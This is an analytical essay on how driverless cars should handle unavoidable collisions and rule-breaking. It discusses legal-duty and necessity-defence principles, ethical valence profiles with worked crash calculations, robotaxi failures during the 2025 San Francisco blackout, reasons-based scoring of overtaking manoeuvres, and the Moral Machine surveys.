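Ford has a policy of always following the law. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes recalls that his project with Ford began with the question of whether this policy should also apply to driverless cars. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues answer that it should, provided that "the law" includes court decisions and legal defences as well as the traffic code. They argue that the code, decisions and defences together form a social contract among road users.

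Their main principle is that a driverless car must maintain a strict duty of care to each road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. The car also obeys every explicit traffic rule, even one that human drivers routinely ignore. It may break a rule only if all of these conditions hold:

- a collision is imminent;
- the car can't avoid it while obeying the rule;
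- obeying would lead to greater harm;
- breaking the rule would not breach the duty of care to anyone else.

These conditions are modelled on the necessity defence, in which defendants admit breaking the law but argue that they had no reasonable alternative and prevented a greater harm. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that a citizen need not "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

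Suppose a driverless car is doing 80 km/h on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, which it may not normally cross. A cyclist doing 20 km/h in the bike lane swerves into the car's lane without looking, 15 metres ahead. If the car responds in a fifth of a second and brakes hard, it will still hit her at about 34 km/h. But it has time to move about a metre and a half sideways.

The planner searches its options in a fixed order, starting with paths that avoid the collision, obey the traffic code and keep a minimum margin from everyone. D'Amato and colleagues define this margin as the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care, and it varies with speed, road surface and the type of road user. If there is no such path, the planner gives up the margin to the cyclist but to nobody else. If that also fails, it may cross the yellow line, as long as the car can return to its lane or reach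 another safe state afterwards. With no oncoming traffic, the car therefore swerves round her. In 2016 a Texas court took a similar view of human drivers, holding that leaving a lane is no offence when it is prudent in order to avoid "a cyclist who has strayed from his bike lane".

If a car is oncoming, the driverless car has to stay on its own side. It brakes and steers as hard as it can within the space it has, so it hits the cyclist less hard. Gerdes justifies this on the grounds that the cyclist created the conflict, while the people in the oncoming car were obeying the law and could expect others to do the same. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also assigns blame for a crash, but Gerdes wanted an explicit answer to what the car does when it can't avoid one.

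This rule is much easier to program than a rule that minimises harm, because the car doesn't have to predict who will be injured or how badly. But it also ignores how slight a collision would be, so the car may not scrape an oncoming vehicle's door to save the cyclist's life, or even pass that vehicle too closely. If the minimum margin is one metre and swerving would leave 60 centimetres, the car hits the cyclist although it could have missed everyone. D'Amato and colleagues recognise that an overly cautious margin can rule out useful escapes. Whoever sets the margin therefore also decides how much danger to a bystander is acceptable to save the cyclist.

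American law is more flexible than this. Florida's jury instructions on the necessity defence, which the paper reproduces, require the harm avoided to outweigh the harm caused. A human driver who scraped a door to avoid killing someone would have a good chance of being excused. D'Amato and colleagues adopt a stricter rule than the law they appeal to, and they need a moral reason for it.

### Law made for human reflexes

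Lin's distinction between a startled driver and a programmer who chooses in advance is a problem for this whole approach. The necessity defence was designed for people who act in an emergency and explain themselves to a jury later. A company instead has to turn phrases such as a "reasonable and prudent" following distance into numbers beforehand.

D'Amato and colleagues reply that courts should judge programming decisions by the same standard of reasonableness as human actions. That seems right, and courts already judge some choices that companies make years before a crash, such as where to put a fuel tank. Because a company has time to think, courts have reason to expect more care from it than from a startled driver, but they can still apply the same legal standard.

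A more practical difficulty is that few relevant rulings exist. Most traffic violations go unnoticed, and only a tiny fraction reach an appeal court, whose decision holds in one state. The Texas ruling on stray cyclists doesn't bind a court in California, so engineers can only make a sensible guess about how courts elsewhere would rule.

The authorities also tolerate a good deal of lawbreaking by human drivers. In 2018 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, asked whether driverless cars should sometimes mount the kerb, exceed the speed limit or edge through pedestrians. According to MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018), one option was to copy the tolerance that British police give speeding drivers, 10 per cent of the limit plus two miles per hour, which would let a car do 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. D'Amato and colleagues would forbid this unless a collision was imminent,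 and they tell companies that dislike a rule to take it up with regulators. This is more open than letting each company choose which laws to follow, though it will sometimes make the cars slower than the traffic around them.

The law gives the least guidance on routine driving. Where a rule requires judgement, D'Amato and colleagues let the car choose manoeuvres that keep traffic moving, so long as the risk is not "unreasonable". Many American states require drivers to leave at least three feet when passing a cyclist, so a car programmed to leave three feet and one programmed to leave six both comply. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have explored such routine decisions far less than crash dilemmas.

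### People whose injuries cost less

Companies that design their cars to minimize liability may protect people unequally. American courts usually include lost earnings in the damages for a death, so a surgeon's death tends to cost more than a cleaner's or a pensioner's. Suppose a company could prevent one death in each of two districts by spending $4 million per district on detailed mapping and slower driving. If it expected to pay $8 million for the death in the rich district and $2 million for the one in the poor district, it would save money only by protecting the rich district, even if its cars had no information about the people they passed.

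D'Amato and colleagues can reply that the duty of care is owed to all road users, whatever they earn. A company that followed their principles would keep the same safety margins in both districts. This shows that the company in the example would be acting wrongly, but Casey's point is that it would profit from doing so.

Casey argues instead that people who find the cars' decisions unethical should change the law rather than preach to the companies. A legislature could, for example, set a minimum payment for every death, or impose fines that don't depend on who was hurt. With a minimum of $8 million, the company in the example would have the same reason to protect both districts. This is a good remedy once lawmakers notice the problem, but it does little for people with little political influence.

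### When nobody is at fault

Gerdes justifies hitting the stray cyclist on the grounds that she created the conflict, but a gust of wind might have blown her into the lane. Gerdes himself mentions mechanical failures, falling trees and sinkholes as causes of collisions in which no other road user has breached a duty.

In such cases, the principles still require the car to do all it can to avoid the cyclist without endangering anyone else, just as they would if she had been careless. But she isn't at fault, so blame can't explain why she should bear the danger rather than the people in the oncoming car. The remaining reason is that it is worse to endanger someone who was safe than to fail to save someone already in danger. Many people would accept that, but it is a moral claim about harming and allowing harm, much like the one Keeling drew from trolley cases.

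The principles provide less guidance when everyone the car might hit is already in danger. Suppose a car's brakes fail on a hill, with a cyclist on the left of its lane and a pedestrian lawfully crossing on the right, and the car can miss either but not both. Neither is an uninvolved bystander whom the car would be putting in danger by swerving, and the instruction to use all available control to reduce the impact doesn't settle which of them to spare.

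A defender of the legal approach could say that either choice is then lawful if the company maintained the brakes and compensates the victim. For a case this rare, that may be good enough. But a company that followed Casey's logic would spare whoever was likely to cost more in damages. To prevent that, the company would need a further rule, such as choosing the path with the lowest impact speed regardless of who is on it.

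### Emergency scenes and failed traffic signals

In 2025 and 2026, public argument about exceptional situations mostly concerned robotaxis that stopped in the wrong place. The best-documented case is the power cut that stalled Waymo cars in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent confirmation requests to remote staff at once that a backlog built up.

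*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a regulatory filing, draws on Waymo's own figures. The 829 Waymo cars in the area affected by a power cut stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. In 96 per cent of these cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters on two calls, one of them to the fire that had caused the power cut. An emergency dispatcher who rang Waymo's hotline spent 53 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold.

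These delays happened because the arrangement for checking with staff, which had worked in smaller power cuts, failed, and not because of a gap in traffic law. The rule for dark signals was clear, and Waymo had programmed it into its cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The episode supports the view that companies need competent engineering and enough staff more than they need moral theory.

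However, the case exposes a weakness in treating the duty of care as a margin around the car. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may still be keeping its distance from everybody nearby. Traffic law requires drivers to make way for ambulances, but the exception that permits breaking a rule applies only when a collision is imminent. It doesn't cover a car at a red light that could let an ambulance through by edging forward.

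Liability is also a weak incentive here. SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut, and a patient who sued would have the same difficulty. A company that considered only expected damages might see extra staff for a rare blackout as a waste of money. Waymo nevertheless apologised, updated its software so that cars would cross dark junctions more decisively, and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents. Publicity and the need for permits probably influenced it more than the prospect of lawsuits.

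Officials have since moved to change the incentives, much as Casey recommends. NHTSA (2026) told developers on 8 July that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and flashing lights. The agency rejected the claim that such scenes are rare "edge cases", and noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines or jail. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported a proposal that month to fine the companies too. According to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), new rules in Texas will require licences and emergency response plans.

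Fines may work when driverless cars block ambulances, because this happens often enough for a company to learn from the penalty. They are less suitable for disasters. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake, flood or fire. A fine afterwards would be little use to anyone trapped behind them. A Carnegie Mellon computer scientist quoted by KQED argued that regulators would be derelict not to require some proof now that the cars could handle an earthquake.

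In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) proposes making this kind of proof part of the safety test. Makers would have to identify situations in which ordinary rules may conflict with emergency directions or people's safety, such as a police officer waving traffic through against the signal, and demonstrate what the car does. They would also have to define what remote helpers may authorise. He also wants the public to have a plain-language "safety contract" describing how the cars behave around emergency crews, school buses, cyclists and pedestrians. This keeps the idea of a contract among road users but requires the company to state its commitments before anything goes wrong.

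### A borrowed moral basis

D'Amato and colleagues write that their principles leave "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate". Companies can probably do without the debate, but the principles do have a moral basis. The paper relies on a theory of the social contract in which a driver's only ethical obligation is to fulfil their legal duties, and many philosophers reject that theory. It also cites the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who drew on Ronald Dworkin's maxim that rights trump utility, to explain why a car may not sacrifice one person for the good of others.

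Thomson's 1985 paper, which D'Amato and colleagues cite, only partly supports the principles. She held that rights can outweigh the greater good, but she also thought that a bystander may divert a trolley from five people towards one, which is quite close to what the principles forbid a car to do. The ban on drawing in an uninvolved person is defensible, but it does not follow directly from Thomson's view or from American law.

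Casey leaves the morality to voters, so companies don't have to supply a moral basis. Strict liability and contributory negligence can lead to opposite choices about the five teenagers, so voters need some view of which choice is better to decide which rule to adopt. They can form that view while the cars are running. D'Amato and colleagues, by contrast, think the existing law is already complete enough.

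Borrowing from traffic law has an advantage over starting afresh because legislatures and courts have developed it in public, people already live under it, and voters can have it changed, though this is not a full political justification. A company could state before release, in a page or two, that its cars never save one person by endangering another and obey the traffic code except to avoid a collision. This would give it a rule for unavoidable harm without delaying release. The company would still have to explain the choices the law leaves open, such as why its cars pass cyclists at three feet when they could leave six.

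## The case for adding conflict rules to structural criteria

If a car's brakes fail on a hill and it can miss either a cyclist or a pedestrian but not both, traffic law gives its maker little guidance on which to spare. Evans and colleagues, a team of philosophers and roboticists, think the maker should write a rule for such cases before the car is allowed on public roads. For ordinary driving, they think sound engineering and an accountable company are enough.

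### A moral problem without a moral machine

Evans and colleagues first argue that a car cannot be a moral agent, because a computer runs algorithms on symbols whose meaning people supply. A program that labels a photograph "cat" doesn't know what a cat is, and a learning system that picks the action with the highest expected reward doesn't know why its designers wanted that reward. Evans and colleagues worry that people who credit such a machine with moral judgement will then hold it responsible for its actions, and perhaps give it legal personhood. They want responsibility to stay with the people who design, build and run it.

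People dispute whether computers understand anything, but the point about responsibility holds either way. A company that sold a car capable of moral reasoning would still have chosen to put it on the road.

The maker of a machine without values still has a moral problem, as Evans and colleagues show with a coffee machine that serves young men and never old women. It takes no coins or orders, so no customer asked for that result, and only the people behind the program could have prevented it. Evans and colleagues call such devices "spontaneously acting machines" and hold that designers may not release them into society without building in limits on the harm they can do. A robotaxi is such a machine, since its passenger chooses the destination but not how closely it passes a cyclist.

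### Where structural ethics stops

Structural ethics covers the conduct of the people around the machine. Under it, a maker would be wrong to hide its car's limitations from customers, and a company would be wrong to collect data on road users for vaguely defined purposes. Evans and colleagues think structural ethics is enough for regular driving, where they believe the car can keep everyone safe at once.

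Suppose the coffee machine has one dose of sugar left, and both a thirsty customer and a person with dangerously low blood sugar want it. Structural norms require the owner to be open about how the machine chooses and to answer for the result, but they don't determine who should get the sugar. The owner needs tactical ethics to decide that, for example a rule of first come, first served. A tactical rule for a car might always put the safety of a child on foot before that of the passengers.

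Evans and colleagues apply tactical ethics to risky manoeuvres as well as unavoidable collisions, so the situations it covers are hard to separate from regular driving. Overtaking a cyclist on a narrow street, for example, is routine but somewhat risky.

### Claims, valences and profiles

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, had already set out a method for writing tactical rules, called Ethical Valence Theory. In this theory, everyone near the car has a claim on how it behaves. The worse a person's injuries would be, the stronger their claim, so a pedestrian's claim is often stronger than a passenger's. The approach draws partly on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that a moral principle is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. Like him, they compare claims one person at a time and don't let many small claims add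 up to outweigh a large one.

A valence is a weight on a person's claim that reflects what the public finds acceptable. One example, based on survey evidence such as the Moral Machine experiment, ranks people by age and means of travel. Pedestrians under 18 come first, followed by pedestrians over 65, young car passengers, old car passengers, other adult pedestrians and finally other adults in cars.

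A profile is the decision rule that combines claims and valences. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the road user with the highest valence unless doing so would put its own passengers at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless doing so would put someone with a higher valence at severe risk. Evans and colleagues deliberately leave open which profile is right.

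### The weight in the planner

The 2023 chapter builds the valences into a planner much like the one Roff described, which chooses actions for their expected rewards now and later. The reward for a single step is

performance + traffic + Σ wᵢ × proximityᵢ

if there is no collision, and

wᵢ × c

if the car hits road user i. Performance covers matters such as keeping to the lane and making progress. The other terms are penalties and so are negative. The traffic term penalises breaches of the traffic code, and proximityᵢ becomes a larger penalty when the car's next move makes it close in on road user i faster. In an earlier version of the planner, the collision penalty c was the same whoever the car hit. The weight wᵢ, which depends on the valences of that road user and of the car's passengers, changes this.

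Suppose that a car gains 10 points for performance and loses 4 for proximity if it keeps its speed past a pedestrian, and gains 7 and loses 2 if it slows down. If the pedestrian's weight is 1, keeping its speed scores 6 and slowing down scores 5, so the car keeps its speed. If the weight is 2, the scores are 2 and 3, so the car slows down.

Nobody in this example is about to crash. In 2020 Evans and colleagues had the planner use valences only when every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule. By 2023 they wanted valences to apply in all driving. That is an improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with their view that regular driving involves no conflict between people's claims. If the car could fully satisfy everyone at once, valences would make no difference.

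### One crash under two profiles

When every action leads to a collision, the planner stops counting performance and estimates harm instead. For road user k, the harm is

hₖ = cₖ × |v_after − v_before|

where the constant cₖ stands for physical vulnerability and the rest is the change in that person's velocity in the crash. The expected harm of an action weights each possible outcome by its probability, as in Goodall's formula.

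The 2020 paper gives the example of a car carrying a young passenger and two adults at 54 km/h when a child appears ahead, too close for the car to stop. The car can swerve left into an oncoming car with a young and an old person inside, hit the child, or swerve right into a wall. The manoeuvre usually goes as planned, but it may lead to a neighbouring outcome instead. If the car aims at the child, for instance, its passengers have an eight in ten chance of suffering no harm, a one in ten chance of hitting the other car and suffering 8.77 units of harm, and a one in ten chance of hitting the wall and suffering 15.80. Their expected harm is therefore 0.877 + 1.58, or 2.46 units.

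The table gives the expected harms at 54 km/h and at half that speed.

| Manoeuvre | Passengers, 54 km/h | Child on foot, 54 km/h | Other car, 54 km/h | Passengers, 27 km/h | Child on foot, 27 km/h | Other car, 27 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit the oncoming car | 7.02 | 1.57 | 15.12 | 4.08 | 0.56 | 9.76 |
| Hit the child | 2.46 | 12.57 | 1.68 | 1.12 | 4.51 | 1.08 |
| Hit the wall | 12.64 | 1.57 | 0 | 4.86 | 0.56 | 0 |

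Evans and colleagues count a crash as severe if the change in speed exceeds a limit, typically set where the chance of a serious injury reaches 10 per cent. The limit is 28 km/h for people in a car that crashes head-on and 25 km/h for a pedestrian.

At the higher speed, the car would hit either the wall or the child at about 51 km/h. Under risk-averse altruism, it must not expose its passengers to a severe crash to save the child, so it hits her. Under threshold egoism, it must not expose the child to a severe crash to save its passengers, because she ranks higher, so it hits the wall. At the lower speed, it would hit the wall at 22 km/h or the child at 20 km/h, and neither impact would be severe. The altruistic car then hits the wall, and the egoistic car hits the child.

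So the "altruistic" car avoids hitting the child when she would probably survive without serious injury, but runs her over when the impact may kill her. Its choice also changes abruptly at the threshold. If the car would reach the wall at 27 km/h, it spares the child, but at 29 km/h it hits her, although the danger to the passengers is almost the same. A company that published only the name of the profile would badly mislead the public about what its cars do.

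### Rules from Rawls, Mill and Broome

The 2023 chapter adds three profiles based on the work of philosophers. The first follows John Rawls, who held that inequalities are fair only if they work out to everyone's advantage. Evans and colleagues derive three restrictions from this. The car must obey the traffic code even in a dilemma. It must not endanger people who had no part in creating the situation, so it may never drive on the pavement, for example. Within those limits, it should minimise the largest expected harm to any one person while keeping everyone else below a danger threshold. If it cannot keep people below the threshold, valences determine who has the strongest claim to protection.

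The second restriction resembles the ban on endangering bystanders that D'Amato and colleagues proposed. The first is stricter than what they proposed, because they let a car cross a yellow line to avoid a collision. It is also stricter than Evans and colleagues' own 2020 proposal, which put avoiding harm to people above obeying the traffic code.

The second profile, which is utilitarian, follows John Stuart Mill and minimises total expected harm, Σ wₖhₖ. The third draws on John Broome's account of equality and multiplies each term by a measure of how unequal the harm is, so that harm concentrated on one person counts for more than the same amount spread over several. Evans and colleagues propose this third profile because the utilitarian one can in effect target one road user to save the rest.

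With equal weights, Mill's profile applies directly to the crash at 54 km/h. Hitting the wall causes 14.21 units of expected harm in total and hitting the child 16.71, so the car hits the wall. But these figures treat each vehicle as one road user. If every person in a vehicle counts separately and suffers the harm listed for it, the totals are 39.49 for the wall and 23.31 for the child, so the car hits the child. A programmer could choose between these ways of counting without noticing, by deciding how to store the passengers in memory. Adding up harms also conflicts with the rule, taken from Scanlon, that small claims don't combine to outweigh a large one.

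The title *Automated Driving Without Ethics* therefore fits only the car, which does arithmetic. The people who program it have to choose between Rawls and Mill, and between counting vehicles and counting people. Evans and colleagues accept this, writing that implementing a profile is less of a problem than selecting it and justifying it to society. They offer a way to implement a moral basis once somebody has chosen one.

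### How well a car can predict harm

All these profiles depend on estimates of injury, and the estimates in the example are poor. The constant cₖ is meant to reflect that some people are more vulnerable than others. Yet at 54 km/h, the child's harm is 15.7 for a change in speed of 14.1 m/s, and the passengers' harm is 15.8 for a change of 14.2 m/s. The constant is about 1.11 for both, as if a child on foot were no more fragile than a passenger with a seat belt and a crumple zone. If the car minimised the largest expected harm, it would hit the child, because her 12.57 is slightly less than the passengers' 12.64, but a more realistic constant would reverse that choice.

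Evans and colleagues call their way of calculating the constant imperfect and ask for better crash data. Their limits for people in cars come from belted front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55, but the car in the example has a young passenger. The calculation also assumes the car knows everyone's position exactly, while a real car can't tell how the people in another vehicle are sitting or how well that vehicle will withstand the impact. It also ignores any second crash that the first one might cause.

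They reply that the decision depends on valences as well as harm. That doesn't help much when a small error in the estimate can move a crash across the severity threshold and change the victim. Simpler rules are less exposed to this problem. To favour pedestrians and cyclists over people in cars, the software only has to identify the type of road user. The rule will sometimes lead to an outcome that a perfect forecast would have ruled out, but nobody can predict crashes that accurately.

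### Who sets the valences, and may age count?

Evans and colleagues want experts to identify the morally relevant features of the places where a car will drive, and to use studies of public attitudes when they set the valences. Engineers would then specify the acceptable outcomes for a set of standard dilemmas and fit the weights to them. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* has a related aim, a single formula that scores a car's possible actions by society's moral preferences. In either case, somebody has to decide whom to ask, which dilemmas to use and what to do with answers that seem prejudiced.

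The example ranking depends partly on age. A pedestrian of 17 ranks above everybody, while one of 25 ranks below an elderly passenger in a car. If the child in the worked crash were 25, threshold egoism would no longer put her safety above that of the passengers, because one of them is young. Evans and colleagues recognise that German guidelines against weighing personal features would exclude such a ranking, and they suggest that one based on types of road user might be acceptable. That ranking would also put the child first in the worked crash.

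Age could still affect the car's choice through the estimate of harm, because older people suffer worse injuries from the same blow. Sparing an 80-year-old because she is frail is easier to defend than sparing her because of her social worth. But the car would be treating two pedestrians differently because of their ages, and the maker would have to explain why.

The larger question is whether public approval can justify a valence. Evans and colleagues warn that a car that copied popular attitudes might repeat people's prejudices, while one that followed a pure moral theory might behave like what the philosopher Derek Leben calls a "morally superior robot villain", which nobody would want to ride in. They seek a compromise and insist that valences should not measure how popular different groups are.

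Their own coffee machine example shows why approval isn't enough. If a survey found that most people in a town were happy for the machine to serve only young men, the machine would still treat old women unfairly. A company can learn from surveys what people expect of its cars and whether they will use them, so surveys are worth doing. But the company also needs a reason it could give to the person whose claim loses.

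This need not take decades. Evans and colleagues expect designers to review profiles and valences continually and adapt them to different places. A company could choose a simple profile and publish its reasons during testing, then revise the profile as crash data accumulated. But their position does not allow the company to release the car without any rule.

### Scoring manoeuvres by human reasons

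Since 2025 a group at Delft University of Technology has applied a similar idea to routine driving. The group starts from "meaningful human control", a theory which requires, among other things, that an automated system respond to the reasons of the people concerned. Suryana and colleagues asked 18 experts about a car stuck behind a slow cyclist. Double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty and the passenger has to be on time for a meeting. Only one expert, a specialist in law, explicitly said the car should stay behind. Several thought it should overtake. In general, the experts put safety first and treated obedience to traffic law as conditional.

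In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) turn such reasons into scores between 0 and 1. A policymaker's score falls when the car crosses the centre line, and a cyclist's falls when the car comes too close or follows closely for too long. The occupant's score falls after the car has been stuck within 12 metres of the bicycle for ten seconds. If any score drops below 0.7, the car looks for another path. In a simulation this happened after 11.5 seconds. The car then overtook through the opposite lane and finished its trip in 18 seconds instead of 35.

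The trigger was the impatience of the person in the car, and nobody was in danger. D'Amato and colleagues would have made the car wait because no collision was imminent. The Delft researchers acknowledge that their trigger only identifies a conflict and doesn't settle whose reason should take priority.

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, try to compare the alternatives. They score each possible path as

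S = B(w) × Σ wᵢSᵢ

where Sᵢ is the path's average score from the point of view of person i, wᵢ is that person's weight, and B is a factor that penalises unequal weights. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap to the cyclist scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could produce a different winner, and the researchers don't claim to know which weights are right.

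That result should worry cyclists, and the averaging may be partly responsible. If a close pass cuts the cyclist's score to 0.3 for two seconds out of twenty and leaves it at 1 for the rest, the average is still 0.93, although nearly all the danger occurs in those two seconds. The factor B doesn't protect the cyclist either. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number and can't change which path scores highest, and if one person's weight is zero, every path scores zero.

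A more promising use of the method is to work backwards from the paths a car chooses to weights that would explain them. A regulator could do this without seeing the company's source code. This would be especially useful for end-to-end systems, where nobody may have chosen the weights consciously.

Some newer systems use vision-language models, which interpret camera images and explain their decisions in words. The explanation may be a rationalisation that had no influence on the decision. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tests this by asking a model whether to overtake a cyclist, first without and then with a list of human reasons. It also varies the time until an oncoming car arrives, the time spent waiting and whether another vehicle is behind. The reasons moved the model's decisions towards those that experts recommended, though the model responded to some circumstances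 much more than to others. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the researchers had first selected the model and prompting method that agreed best with the experts when given the reasons.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that regular driving divides risk between people. They ran 683 simulated scenarios, including junctions, merges and motorway driving, with three versions of a planner. An egoistic version minimised the risk to the car, an altruistic one minimised the risk to others, and a collective one minimised the average of the two. At one junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two versions waited. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one increased the risk to the car by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and reduced the risk to each of the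 other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic version had the highest overall risk because it exposed the car to so much danger.

The other vehicles in these simulations didn't react to the car, so the percentages may not hold on real streets. But the planner changed how much risk other people bore even though it faced no unavoidable collision. A company could run the same comparison on its own software before release and publish the result and its reasons for the balance it chose.

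## Whether a moral basis could be agreed in advance

Even if a company publishes the reasons for its cars' behaviour, most people may reject those reasons. To find a moral basis that the public would accept, researchers have surveyed opinion and, more recently, trained software on people's judgements. Others think the question should be settled through politics.

### Approving of a car and buying it

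The psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan conducted the best-known surveys. In 2015 they ran six online studies with 1,928 Americans, paying them 25 cents each. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints their 2016 paper with annotations.

| Study | Participants | Subject | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 182 | Killing one passenger to save ten pedestrians | 76% thought this more moral than killing the ten |
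| 2 | 451 | The same choice with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it saved only one, and approval rose with the number |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car, imagining a relative on board | Median likelihood 19 out of 100 for a car that would sacrifice them, 50 for one that would protect them |
| 4 | 267 | Sharing 100 points among algorithms | The car that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
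| 5 | 376 | A law requiring the sacrifice | Average support below 50 out of 100 in every version |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car under such a law | Less likely than without the law |

Most participants thought a car should sacrifice its passenger to save many others, and they were happy for other people to own one, but they preferred a car that protected its passengers for themselves. Governments often solve such problems by imposing one rule on everybody, but the participants disliked that too. Bonnefon and his co-authors concluded that a law requiring such cars might increase deaths by slowing the switch to a safer technology. The earlier calculation of the effects of delay supports this conclusion, because a law that delayed the cars by little more than a day would cancel out a year's benefit from the rule.

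The purchase figures are weak evidence, though, because nobody could buy a driverless car in 2015 and the participants had to guess how they would feel. Few of the people who have since ridden with Waymo could have known whom the car would protect in an unavoidable collision. They might have chosen not to ride if Waymo had advertised a rule that could kill them, so their trips don't refute the surveys.

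The studies show that it is difficult to find a moral basis by asking people what is right, because a majority may agree that a rule is moral and still refuse to live under it.

### Forty million decisions

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then helped to run a much larger study, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw pictures of a driverless car about to crash and chose which of two groups, each of up to five characters, would live while the other died. The characters included babies, doctors, homeless people, criminals and pets. Each session had 13 dilemmas, nearly all drawn from about 26 million possibilities.

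The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as the characters' age, sex, fitness and social status, how many there were, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Because the site combined these factors at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. For age, they calculated

P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)

averaged over all the other factors. The result was 0.49. Since one group always died, visitors must have spared the younger group about three times in four.

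Visitors most strongly preferred saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured pedestrians who were crossing legally. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was so weak that Awad and colleagues doubted its relevance to policy. This is a problem for the proposal that cars should always favour the most vulnerable road user, which had seemed one of the easier rules to agree on.

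The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one includes Latin America and France. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where visitors also cared more about saving women and fit people. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those from more unequal countries put more weight on social status.

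Awad and colleagues find it encouraging that large regions of the world broadly agreed. But they agreed mostly on the direction of each preference, and programming a car also requires knowing how strong each one is. Suppose a car must hit either one child or two pensioners. People in two countries may all want to save the young and to save more lives, yet give opposite answers because age matters more to people in one country and numbers matter more to people in the other.

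### When people may refuse to choose

The website did not let people say that age or sex should make no difference. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) put similar choices to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, and gave about half of them a third option of treating both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. With the third option available, 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment. About 80 per cent wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

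Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the website had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

The Moral Machine researchers answered in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. One could equally well describe the third as killing children and old people indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

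The reply also reports unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who set a slider for each factor after finishing their dilemmas. The most common setting for sex, fitness and social status was the midpoint, which meant equal treatment. For age, most visitors favoured the young. These data are less convincing than the sample size suggests, because each slider started at a position that the site had estimated from the visitor's forced choices.

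It seems clear that people, on reflection, want the car to ignore sex and social status. The majority view on age depends on the question asked. A company could cite one study to support giving priority to children or the other to support refusing to, so public opinion doesn't settle the matter.

Even the preference for saving more lives is in some dispute. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair treat it as perhaps the most important finding of their 2025 book on driverless cars, because 81.6 per cent of people in Bigman and Gray's second study apparently chose saving more lives over treating people equally. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, thinks they misread the table and that 81.6 per cent chose equality. His reading is hard to reconcile with Bigman and Gray's own summary. In their first study, saving more lives was the only preference more popular than equal treatment, and they report that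 the only substantial change in the second study concerned lawfulness.

The principle of treating people equally also doesn't determine what a car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a car that will hit a woman unless it swerves into a man. If the car ignores sex, it could choose at random, which gives her an even chance of survival, or it could stay on course and kill her. Both rules are impartial. In their survey, people preferred staying on course to choosing at random.

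That rule can have terrible results. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car that will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. The best impartial rule is probably to swerve left or right at random, which combines two rules that people usually consider separately.

Some of this disagreement may not matter in practice, because a maker doesn't need public agreement on whether to spare a doctor or a homeless person if its car can't tell them apart. Visitors to the Moral Machine knew everyone's age and occupation and exactly who would die. But Hölzer, who works on driving ethics for Mercedes-Benz, points out that current cars cannot reliably detect age, sex or social status, or always count the people in front of them.

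### From preferences to reasons

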